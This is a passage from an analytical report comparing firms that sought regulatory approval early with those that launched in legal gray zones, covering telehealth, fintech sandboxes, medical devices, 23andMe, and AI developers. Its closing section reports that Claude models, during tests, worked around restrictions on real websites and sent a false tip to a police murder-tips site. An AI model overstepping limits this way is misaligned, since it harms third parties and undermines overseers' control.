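Ro and LifeMD obeyed sooner, but neither became the market leader. LifeMD had revenue of about $212 million in 2024, a seventh of Hims' total. In August 2025 it cut its forecast for the year, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. LifeMD also sells men's health treatments, so its semaglutide decision cannot fully explain the lower forecast and the fall in its shares. Ro is private and publishes no regular accounts. Investors valued it at $7 billion in 2022, before the weight-loss boom, so that figure does not reflect the results of its switch to approved drugs. Hims was larger than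 LifeMD before either sold semaglutide, so comparing the two is a poor test of what the copies earned.

Teladoc is a longer-running comparison. It opened in 2002 and sells mainly to employers and health insurers, which want to know that its doctors have the right licenses. Its doctors do not prescribe controlled drugs. But Teladoc has pushed rules too. It sued in 2015 when the Texas Medical Board moved to require an in-person visit before a doctor could prescribe, and it won an order suspending the rule. Because Teladoc could defend its business openly in court, it never had to stop operating during the case, and the state changed its law in 2017.

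Careful prescribing did not protect Teladoc's market value. Its shares fell from about $300 in early 2021 to below $10 in 2025. It had paid $18.5 billion for Livongo, which helps people manage diabetes, and wrote off most of that in 2022. Cheaper competitors also made video visits an ordinary product. Teladoc's revenue of $626 million in the third quarter of 2025 was still slightly above Hims', but it had stopped growing, while Hims' had risen 49% in a year.

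Teladoc does not offer Adderall or cheap copies of semaglutide, so it passed up two of the fastest-growing products of the period. Given what happened to Done and Cerebral, it lost little by not selling stimulants. Its decision on weight-loss drugs is harder to judge, because a company could have sold the copies lawfully until the spring of 2025 and then stopped.

### What the drugmakers wanted from Hims

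Novo may have reconciled with Hims because of the pressure from Hims' gray-zone copying, or because it wanted access to Hims' audience. The timing gives some support to the first explanation. Novo sued and settled within a month of the $49 pill. A patent case can last years, during which Hims could have kept drawing patients away from Wegovy, and settling ended most of that competition at once. If Hims had stopped copying in 2025, Novo would have had one less reason to want a deal.

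But Hims had a weak bargaining position. The FDA had already forced it to withdraw the pill, and Novo owned the patent. Novo had wanted Hims as a seller in April 2025, along with two rivals that were giving up the copies. Hims had 1.7 million subscribers before it sold any semaglutide, and they were used to paying for prescriptions online without insurance. Drugmakers that want to sell directly to patients have few other ways to reach so many customers like these.

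Eli Lilly's behavior fits this explanation better. On November 6, 2026, Lilly agreed to sell its rival weight-loss drugs, Zepbound and Foundayo, through Hims. Patients pay Lilly's standard self-pay prices, according to Gerlach (2026) in *Lilly–Hims & Hers GLP-1 Deal Tests Whether Convenience Can Deliver Continuity of Care*. Those are $149 a month for Foundayo and $299 for Zepbound, as 康 (2026) reported in *Hims 攜手禮來攻減重市場 直送 FDA 核准藥到府*. Hims did not get its patients a lower price than they could get elsewhere. Its shares fell about 12% on November 9, the next trading day, and by mid-November they were down 39.3% for the year.

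So the drugmakers wanted Hims mostly for its audience, part of which it gained because of the shortage. The gray-zone period helped less. It gave Hims perhaps nine months of better margins, but nothing in the later agreements that Ro and LifeMD didn't also get. Hims' chief executive, Andrew Dudum, presented the same idea as a strategy in November, saying that whoever owns the customer relationship wins, though the quarter's margins suggest that the companies that own the drugs also benefit a good deal.

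### Why the penalties differed so much

| | Done Global | Cerebral | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Stimulants, Schedule II | Stimulants, Schedule II | Semaglutide, not controlled |
| Evidence of intent | Executives dismissed warnings about jail | Written prescribing targets | Open sales under a disputed exception |
| Response to authorities | Deleted records, moved money to China | Removed its chief executive, cooperated | Withdrew the pill |
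| Main result | Prison for two executives, company indicted | $3.65 million forfeited | Patent suit, then a supply deal |

The type of drug determined which laws applied. Selling a Schedule II drug without a legitimate medical purpose is drug trafficking, and Done's executives each faced up to 20 years in prison on the distribution counts. Semaglutide is a prescription drug with serious side effects, but it is not a controlled substance. A company that copies it therefore mainly risks action from the patent owner and the FDA, which usually starts with a warning letter.

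Done's executives went to prison, while Cerebral got an agreement as a company. Both firms sold stimulants, so drug type cannot explain the difference, but the evidence of intent was much worse at Done. Ruthia He offered to buy a luxury car for the first employee to get arrested. Brody told a worried prescriber to give out stimulants "no matter what and not worry about going to jail". Cerebral's managers also knew that their targets might encourage unnecessary prescriptions. But stimulants are the usual first treatment for most adults with ADHD, and Cerebral required follow-up visits, so it could defend at least part of what it did on medical grounds.

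Harm to patients was also clearer at Done. Three mothers testified that they had begged the company to stop prescribing to their children, and it kept supplying people whose families had reported psychosis or bipolar disorder. The published facts about Cerebral describe duplicate accounts and drug-seeking patients, but not prescribing that continued despite such warnings from families. By July 2025, the FDA had received more than 600 reports of adverse events with compounded semaglutide, but these cover all sellers, not just Hims, and do not prove that the drug caused the problem.

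How Cerebral and Ruthia He acted once under investigation widened the gap between them. Cerebral removed its chief executive, dropped the targets and stopped prescribing controlled drugs, and prosecutors listed these steps among their reasons for not charging it. He moved staff to messaging apps with disappearing messages after a grand jury had demanded records, then secretly obtained a travel document for China. But separate prosecutors' offices, in New York and California, handled the cases, so some of the difference may reflect their judgment. Cerebral's agreement also protects only the company from charges, not individuals.

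Hims benefited from facing a competitor, Novo, while Done faced prosecutors. Novo had a use for Hims's customers because every patient taking a copy was a possible buyer of Wegovy. Kang's argument that popularity offers little protection where private parties can sue assumes that a competitor has no such use for the defendant's customers. Prosecutors had nothing to sell to Done's patients, so Ruthia He could not offer them a similar deal.

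## What do studies of many firms show?

Studies of many firms can average out accidents that could distort a comparison of two, such as LendingClub reopening three days before Prosper closed. A few also use a rule change that affected some firms but not others. The ride-hailing studies did this with legalization, but they tracked how fast laws changed, not which firms won. Research on finance, medical devices and online privacy tests other parts of the question, such as whether a regulator's approval helps a firm raise money. None of it directly compares license-first firms with similar firms that launched in the gray zone.

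### Approval and investors' money

Britain's FCA admitted the first firms to its regulatory sandbox in 2016. A sandbox lets a young firm try a new product on real customers under supervision, without some of the usual rules. It is a cheaper way to get permission before selling at scale. By 2021, 57 countries had sandboxes.

Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors tested whether the British regulatory sandbox helped firms raise capital. The FCA admits firms in groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) summarizes their result: entry was associated with an increase of about 15% in the average amount raised. *Regulation, information asymmetries and the funding of new ventures* (Aquilina, Cornelli and Sanchez del Villar, 2024) puts the increase at roughly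 $700,000 a firm. The result concerns investment, not customers, and the FCA chose which applicants to admit.

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same program and doubted that the sandbox itself had helped. Of the 111 firms that entered between 2016 and 2019, they could use 46 to study company size and 38 to study fundraising. They paired each with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year that had not entered the sandbox.

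| | Matched firms outside | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average number of employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |

The sandbox firms were ahead before they entered, which suggests that better firms applied or that the FCA picked them. Their later growth in staff was too small and uneven to distinguish from chance once Hellmann and colleagues allowed for the firms' age.

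The fundraising test covered only 38 firms, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The published estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six in a firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter. A six-point rise from a base of 20% would matter a good deal to a start-up.

Firms outside the sandbox did seem to gain. Across 23 industries, more start-ups opened two or three quarters after a firm in the same industry had entered the sandbox, and more outsiders raised money after a year. Hellmann and colleagues give an example of how this could happen. Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms knew that the regulator would probably accept the same method, without having paid to negotiate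 it. However, the study cannot fully rule out that the FCA admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

In June 2015, New York began requiring crypto businesses that operate in the state or serve its residents to hold a BitLicense. Applicants must disclose detailed business plans and financial statements. Aquilina and colleagues followed 152 crypto firms from two years before the rule to two years after it, comparing those based in New York with similar firms elsewhere. On average, the New York firms each raised over $1.1 million more.

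The gain was largest for young firms, which investors know least about. Foreign investors, small investment firms and investors new to crypto also put more into New York companies afterward. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the disclosure rules made it easier to tell good projects from bad ones. When they repeated the test as if California had adopted the rule, young firms there had no such gain, so the New York gain probably was not part of a general boom in places with many investors.

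The researchers did not test how holding a BitLicense affected a firm. Many of the New York companies, such as software developers, did not need one, while a Californian exchange with New York customers needed one but counted as a comparison firm. When the researchers controlled for other differences, the average gain for all New York firms became too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although the result for young firms held up. Firms that have to pay for a license may also raise more money partly to cover that cost.

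### The first applicant waits longest

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured the delay a firm faces when it is the first to submit a new kind of product to a regulator. She used 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, whose makers applied to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices with the same design and function. The first device in a code spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than the second. The journal version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same figures.

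Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 new drugs, the review took about 2% longer for each later place in line for a given type of treatment. The FDA has regulated drugs for much longer than devices, and it expects most drugs to go through the same three phases of trials. Device trials take many forms, so the first applicant and the agency have to work out what evidence would be enough.

Stern tested whether the delay came from unfamiliar technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some later models in new product codes because of design changes such as a second electrode. The agency already understood how defibrillators worked, but the first model in a new code still took longer to get approved. Across heart devices, technical novelty explained almost none of the delay once she accounted for whether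 the product code was new.

Uncertainty about what an application should contain mattered much more. Makers of drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, began applying in 2002, but the FDA did not publish its criteria for judging them until 2008, after it had approved four. Stern found nine types of device for which the agency published such guidance after approving several products. Reviews of later applications were about 40%, or 6.1 months, shorter. Firms that applied early therefore helped establish a standard that their competitors could use for free.

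Stern estimated that the pioneer's extra wait cost upwards of 7% of what it takes to bring a device to market. Pioneers didn't necessarily lose overall. She calculated that the extra 7.2 months was 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, which implies roughly three to four years without a competitor. But firms short of money seem to have judged the wait too expensive. Among makers of heart devices, these firms made up a 25 to 52% smaller share of pioneers than of followers, depending on how she defined a shortage of money.

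Her data include only devices that the FDA approved, so a company that ran out of money during its trials does not appear. She measured time in review, not sales. Because every maker of these devices needed approval before selling, the study has no gray-zone firms for comparison.

Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied the effects of the FDA relaxing its rules for some established types of device but not others. More firms entered the markets for the deregulated types, the number and quality of new technologies rose, and prices fell for procedures that used the devices. Innovation increased most among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation, as one would expect if the cost of approval is largely fixed. But the FDA probably chose devices that it considered well understood, so the same change might have had a very different effect on a new and poorly understood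 product.

### Genetic tests and 23andMe

Firms can also try to influence the standard while the regulator is still deciding. Gao and McDonald (2022), in *Shaping Nascent Industries*, studied how start-ups selling personal genetic tests dealt with unclear rules. The working paper, McDonald (2020), compares several cases using 86 interviews and company records. It divides the start-ups' behavior into anticipating, reacting to and shaping rules. It calls one way of shaping rules "regulatory co-creation", in which the firm and the regulator develop the rules through their dealings with each other.

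This kind of research is good at finding strategies that a statistical study would miss. It cannot estimate how much a strategy helped, because the industry had few firms and people may explain their decisions differently once they know how things turned out.

23andMe, the best-known company in the industry, began in 2006 and sold a kit that let customers mail in saliva and read about their genetic risk of disease. The FDA had long claimed authority over genetic tests but had not enforced it against most of them, so the company was operating in the gray zone. In 2010 the agency told sellers that it intended to regulate their services as medical devices. On November 22, 2013, it ordered 23andMe to "immediately discontinue marketing" its Personal Genome Service, according to Bio-IT World's *23andMe Pursues Health Research in the Shadow of the FDA* (2014). The order came about six years after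 the first sales, an enforcement lag close to Binance's.

23andMe stopped giving new American customers health reports but kept selling ancestry reports. In February 2015 the FDA authorized its test for a gene variant linked to Bloom syndrome, a rare disorder that parents can pass on without having it themselves. The Center for Genetics and Society's *US Regulators Try to Tame 'Wild West' of DNA Testing* noted that the agency could not practically review the huge number of possible tests so carefully. The FDA said it intended to exempt similar carrier tests from advance review, so later sellers would not have to repeat 23andMe's work. In 2017 it authorized 23andMe's reports on the risk of ten diseases.

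23andMe had a legal product and a strong brand, but it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That June a court approved the sale of nearly all its assets to a nonprofit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki (23andMe, 2025). Global News reported the price as $305 million. The FDA's order was probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy, since it came more than eleven years earlier and the FDA had since let the company sell health reports again. Customers need to buy a DNA test only once, and a breach of their genetic data had damaged trust in the company.

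Navigenics and deCODE Genetics, 23andMe's early rivals, had both left the consumer market before the FDA's 2013 order. 23andMe survived for another decade, which is a point in favor of legalizing later, but none of the three built a durable business, so the industry's weak demand probably mattered more than how any of them handled the FDA.

### Privacy law and the largest suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies collect and use personal data. Its effects show which firms do well when a government imposes compliance on a whole market at once. The best evidence concerns the outside companies that websites use for advertising, traffic measurement and similar services.

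Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked these suppliers on more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites' use of them for EU visitors fell by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, rose by 17%. Most of the increase in concentration came from services owned by Google and Facebook.

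Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law to six months after. They too found that suppliers generally lost business, but Google lost relatively less and so gained market share in advertising and analytics.

Johnson and colleagues found that the increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Both studies count websites rather than revenue, so a supplier on a million tiny sites can look more important than one that earns far more from a few large ones.

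The advantage also did not clearly go to firms that had complied early. Website owners who wanted fewer suppliers might have kept Google because its tools were useful or because a large company seemed safer. In January 2019 the French privacy regulator fined Google €50 million for breaching the same law. Google's size seems to have protected its market share better than good compliance would have.

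The effect on new products was larger. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to the law and found that the number of new apps fell by half. But these figures give apps that nobody opened the same weight as popular ones.

### Estimates that depend on their assumptions

*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in Kennedy School Review, a student publication at Harvard, uses a simulation to illustrate why firm size might matter. The simulated AI start-up's compliance spending has a fixed part and a part equal to 5% of revenue. When the fixed part triples, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while a technology giant's barely changes.

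The start-up's result follows from the assumptions. Tripling the fixed cost takes 20 percentage points off the margin only if that cost was already 10% of revenue. The model start-up therefore spends 15% of its revenue on compliance before the increase and 35% afterward. The simulation illustrates how fixed costs affect margins but is not evidence that real start-ups face costs this high.

Kennedy School Review also gives figures from one real company, PerceptIn, which makes small self-driving vehicles. It budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the regulatory process in a European city, but the work took 400 days and $200,000. In China, which had no detailed testing standards, it designed its own tests and spent $25,000 a month on them. Compliance cost an average of $344,000 per project, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. The compliance average appears too high,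 since the company counts $500,000 spent on a Japanese project, part of which went to marketing to win officials' confidence. The writers drew on their own experience at PerceptIn, so they were not neutral.

Some widely repeated figures deserve no weight, such as the claim that 73% of fintech start-ups fail because of compliance problems. Crowdfund Insider's *Fintech Startups Are Failing Due to Regulatory Compliance Issues* reported a version of it, "nearly three-quarters" within three years, from Hare Strategy Group, a consultancy that sells help with regulation. The firm said it had analyzed more than 400 ventures, but the article doesn't explain how the firm decided why each one failed, and start-ups usually have several problems when they close. The figure is also implausibly high, since only about four in ten new American businesses close within three years for any reason.

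### Where the findings agree and conflict

The most consistent finding is that the first firm to deal with a regulator does work that benefits its rivals. In Stern's study, later applicants got through review faster once the FDA had published its criteria. Start-ups outside the British sandbox raised more money after others had entered it, and sellers of carrier tests could follow 23andMe. A cautious firm can therefore let a competitor settle the standard and then apply, instead of applying first or launching illegally. This suits firms in markets without a strong network effect.

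Researchers disagree about whether rules discourage small firms. The device and privacy studies suggest that they do, but Aquilina and colleagues found that New York's rule helped young firms most. The difference may depend on what investors and customers already knew. Crypto in 2015 was full of scams, so a disclosure rule gave honest start-ups a way to stand out. Buyers already understood the medical devices that the FDA deregulated, so they lost little information when a review was removed. No one has tested this explanation directly. It would fit Stern's finding that clear criteria shorten reviews, because a start-up can gain from a demanding rule if it would otherwise not know what the regulator wants.

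The sandbox studies all found that firms in the sandbox were more attractive to investors, but they explain this differently. Cornelli and colleagues used a statistical model that let the effect of entry vary with a firm's fixed characteristics, whereas Hellmann and colleagues only controlled for those characteristics. If Cornelli and colleagues are right, a firm can expect supervision to help it raise money. If Hellmann and colleagues are right, a weak firm would gain little from admission, and a strong one would have found investors anyway.

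## What has early caution cost or won AI developers?

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, trained its first chatbot in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the consumer market. Google had also built a chatbot before ChatGPT and kept it from the public. By October 2026, though, more American businesses were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. The next month, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic probably lost consumers because of the 2022 delay. It is much harder to show that caution won it business customers, who seem to have come mainly for help with writing software.

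### The chatbots that stayed inside

In February 2019, OpenAI decided that GPT-2, an early text generator, was too dangerous to release in full, and it published the model in stages over the rest of the year, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The delay did OpenAI little harm because hardly anyone was selling such models yet.

Google had more to lose. It presented LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of its engineers, wanted to release it to the public. Google declined, and they left that year to found Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or famous characters. In August 2022 Google let small groups try a few limited LaMDA demonstrations. ChatGPT launched three months later and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

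That December, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had delayed because a company of its size risked more damage to its reputation than a startup did and had to move more conservatively. The fear was reasonable, because chatbots make things up and people rely on Google for facts. When Google hurriedly announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, the promotional material contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

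Anthropic gave a different reason for holding back its first model. In a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it had used the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude once the gap between the model and what the public could already use had narrowed. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), the founders believed that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded companies were among the leaders. After ChatGPT, holding Claude back no longer slowed anyone down. Claude went on sale on March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

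Google has since closed much of the gap with ChatGPT. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, while ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra. ChatGPT is still ahead, because weekly users are a stricter measure. Google could put Gemini into its search engine, browser and phone software. Anthropic had no comparable products, and about 85% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to the investment firm InterCapital (2026).

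Nobody can say what Claude would have earned in 2022 if it had launched then. Anthropic was about a year old and had little computing capacity, and OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Google's case is clearer, since it had the model, the money and the users. Google also lost people because of its caution, and in August 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer and De Freitas back.

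### Who leads among businesses

Anthropic's share-sale prospectus gave investors the first detailed view of its accounts. Revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. The company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over those nine months. Most of its much larger net loss was an accounting charge that arose because the company's value had risen.

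Comparisons with OpenAI rely on surveys and spending data that give conflicting results. The table uses three of these sources. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies. SaaStr (2026) reported an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, used payments that businesses made through Ramp, a corporate card company where he is the lead economist.

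| Source and date | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies using its models in live products or operations | 44% | 78% |
| SaaStr, March 2026 | Companies using it and planning to continue | 48% | 56% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | American businesses paying it | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Some of the difference is timing, because Anthropic was growing throughout the period. The samples also differ, and each survey came from an investor in the company it ranked first. Wang and colleagues, who work for the OpenAI investor Andreessen Horowitz, left out the coding start-ups that buy a great deal from Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, included start-ups in its mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders and found that Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI, whose share had dropped from 50% to 25%, according to the release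 that BigDATAwire (2025) published.

Ramp's data do not depend on what executives remember, but they are skewed in other ways. Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that they cover more than 70,000 American companies, lean toward technology firms, and miss many large corporations that pay in other ways. They also measure the number of customers rather than spending, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as one that spends millions. According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from this market.

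### Did safety bring those customers?

The best evidence that safety wins customers comes from Menlo's 2024 survey (quoted in Willison, 2024). Companies that switched models cited security and safety most often, at 46%, slightly ahead of price at 44%, performance at 42% and new capabilities at 41%. The gaps are small, and Menlo is an investor with a stake in the answer. The category also combines two different concerns, since a bank may want to know that a supplier will not leak its customers' records, which has little to do with whether the model might help someone build a weapon.

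The same passage also attributes Anthropic's growth to companies moving from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Sonnet became the best model available. Anthropic's share doubled to 24% that year.

Later evidence points more firmly to Claude's ability, particularly in coding, as a reason for its rise. Anthropic launched Claude Code, which edits and tests software on its own, in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released its first rival tool. Executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues said they adopted Claude for software development and data analysis because its capabilities had improved rapidly. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models, compared with 46% of OpenAI's customers using OpenAI's newest. Enterprise Technology Research also credited coding assistants with much of Claude's growth from 21% to 48% of companies in a year. In October 2026, engineering teams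 accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

*Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that when Anthropic passed OpenAI on Ramp in April 2026, OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks for less, and switching cost almost nothing. Businesses were paying extra for Claude, whatever their reason, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic won by being cheap.

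Cloud distribution probably helped. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A company that already has a contract with Amazon can add Claude without approving a new supplier. But it can usually add a competing model just as easily, so the marketplaces better explain how Claude reached buyers than why buyers picked it. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of large companies preferred established suppliers when available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and easy procurement. The trust these companies cited mostly favored Microsoft.

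Safety may still have helped indirectly. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021, when the company had no product. Many employees also joined for the safety mission, and Anthropic told investors that it could lose people if they came to feel the company was not living up to it. If those employees built a better coding model, Anthropic's reputation for caution contributed to its sales even though buyers never asked about it. But a company that attracts unusually good researchers would probably do well under most policies, and nobody has separated this selection effect from the effect of caution itself.

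The customers are not tied to Anthropic either. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were using or testing three or more model families. Sacra cites a press report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling its own legal product.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most public act of caution was refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted permission for any lawful use. On February 27, 2026, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

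Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected similar limits on surveillance and weapons. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

The courts have split on whether the designation was lawful. On August 27 a federal judge in California held that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) adds that the judge found a violation of the company's free-speech rights. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Both rulings can stand because the government had used two different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith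 Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, which is awkward for a company whose selling point is control over its models.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which took in that much roughly every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The larger danger was that contractors and cautious corporate buyers would leave too. Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but gave no figure. Nolan reports that the company also warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

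Any such losses were too small to stop Anthropic's overall growth. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that the share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic rose from 24.4% in February to 30.6% in March, the largest monthly gain on record. This is weak evidence that customers were rewarding Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, because February's gain had also been a record and almost all of February came before the designation. DIGIT reported from the same data that Anthropic was already winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI.

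Code Mastery Centre's blog *Anthropic's Rise* (2026) reports that on one day, deletions of the ChatGPT app rose 295%, to about four times the usual number, and Claude became the most popular download on Apple's App Store. On a normal day, though, only a tiny fraction of users delete ChatGPT. OpenAI had also begun showing advertisements to some users that month, which annoyed people who had no view on the Pentagon. The boycott does not seem to have hurt OpenAI for long. By August ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users, and OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp rose from 35.2% in March to 40.6% in October.

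The government acted again in June, when the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them once the department lifted the restrictions.

### Holding back a model that could hack

According to press reports summarized by the blog AnIntent (2026), Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic has since sold its strongest technology in two versions. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model with different safeguards, is available only to customers in trusted programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

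The table sets the company's revenue, as given by Sacra, beside these events.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | Pentagon designation |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Mythos Preview withheld, new models switched off for a time |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Price cuts, complaints about Fable 5, two court rulings |

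Withholding Mythos Preview had no visible effect on Anthropic's sales. Annualized sales rose from $30 billion early in the second quarter to $47 billion by late May, though they might have grown faster if the company had offered the stronger model. But Anthropic was also short of computing capacity that spring, according to VentureBeat (2026). A firm that cannot serve all its existing customers loses less by withholding a product, because it can use that computing capacity to sell its other products.

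Fable 5, the version that anyone could buy, was hurt more. Anthropic told customers that it had to keep their data for 30 days. According to Сизов, Kharazian called the model a disappointment in August and blamed its price and data-storage requirements that he said regulators had set. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) also described "mediocre adoption". Price was part of the reason. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down.

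The data rule was a precaution that buyers disliked. Keeping a record of what people ask a model lets its developer check later for attempted misuse, but to a law firm or a hospital that record is another copy of confidential material that could leak. OpenAI offered customers new privacy protections that same month. Menlo's 46% may partly reflect this concern, because many buyers who say they care about security and safety probably mean the safety of their own data.

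In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the company's slower third quarter to data retention, unpopular versions of its Opus model, a strong new rival from OpenAI, and possibly a summer lull. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4% of the total, so price cuts cannot explain much of the slowdown.

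### What safety failures cost the faster movers

In 2022 Character.AI launched the kind of product that Google had declined to release. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots, and his mother sued both companies that October. Other families also sued. In late 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms. Google was sued despite its caution over LaMDA because it had paid to bring back Character.AI's founders and license the company's technology.

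This is one of the few cases where an AI company lost part of its market because of a safety failure. Even here, though, the loss came from the company banning teenagers, who were not leaving on their own. They had been among its keenest customers, and some protested.

OpenAI's legal trouble grew along with its audience. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI added age checks and explained how it used people's data. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. OpenAI introduced parental controls. ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than a billion in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some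 internal targets for users and revenue, but competition from Google and Anthropic is at least as likely a cause as the lawsuits.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that buyers punish carelessness. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X. Within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same amount it had offered Anthropic. In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it for a time, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

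Fewer than 2% of businesses on Ramp were paying xAI early that year, according to DIGIT. In October 6.3% were, up from 4.1% in September, and Kharazian described xAI as the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. He attributed its growth to a good coding product, a popular agent and large computing capacity, and much the same explanation fits Anthropic. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June, a record that Anthropic broke five months later. Grok did not deter investors, but the listing is weak evidence of what they think of it, because most of SpaceX's value lies in rockets and satellites.

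The lawsuits are slow, and a large verdict could still change the financial outcome. Binance, for example, pleaded guilty years after it launched. The companies might also have grown even faster with a cleaner record. But on the evidence so far, users have rarely left an AI company because its product harmed someone else.

### How cautious was the cautious company?

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report this "unacceptable", The Business Times reported that month. Anthropic had run the tests to find out whether its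 models were safe, so the harm came from its safety testing. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

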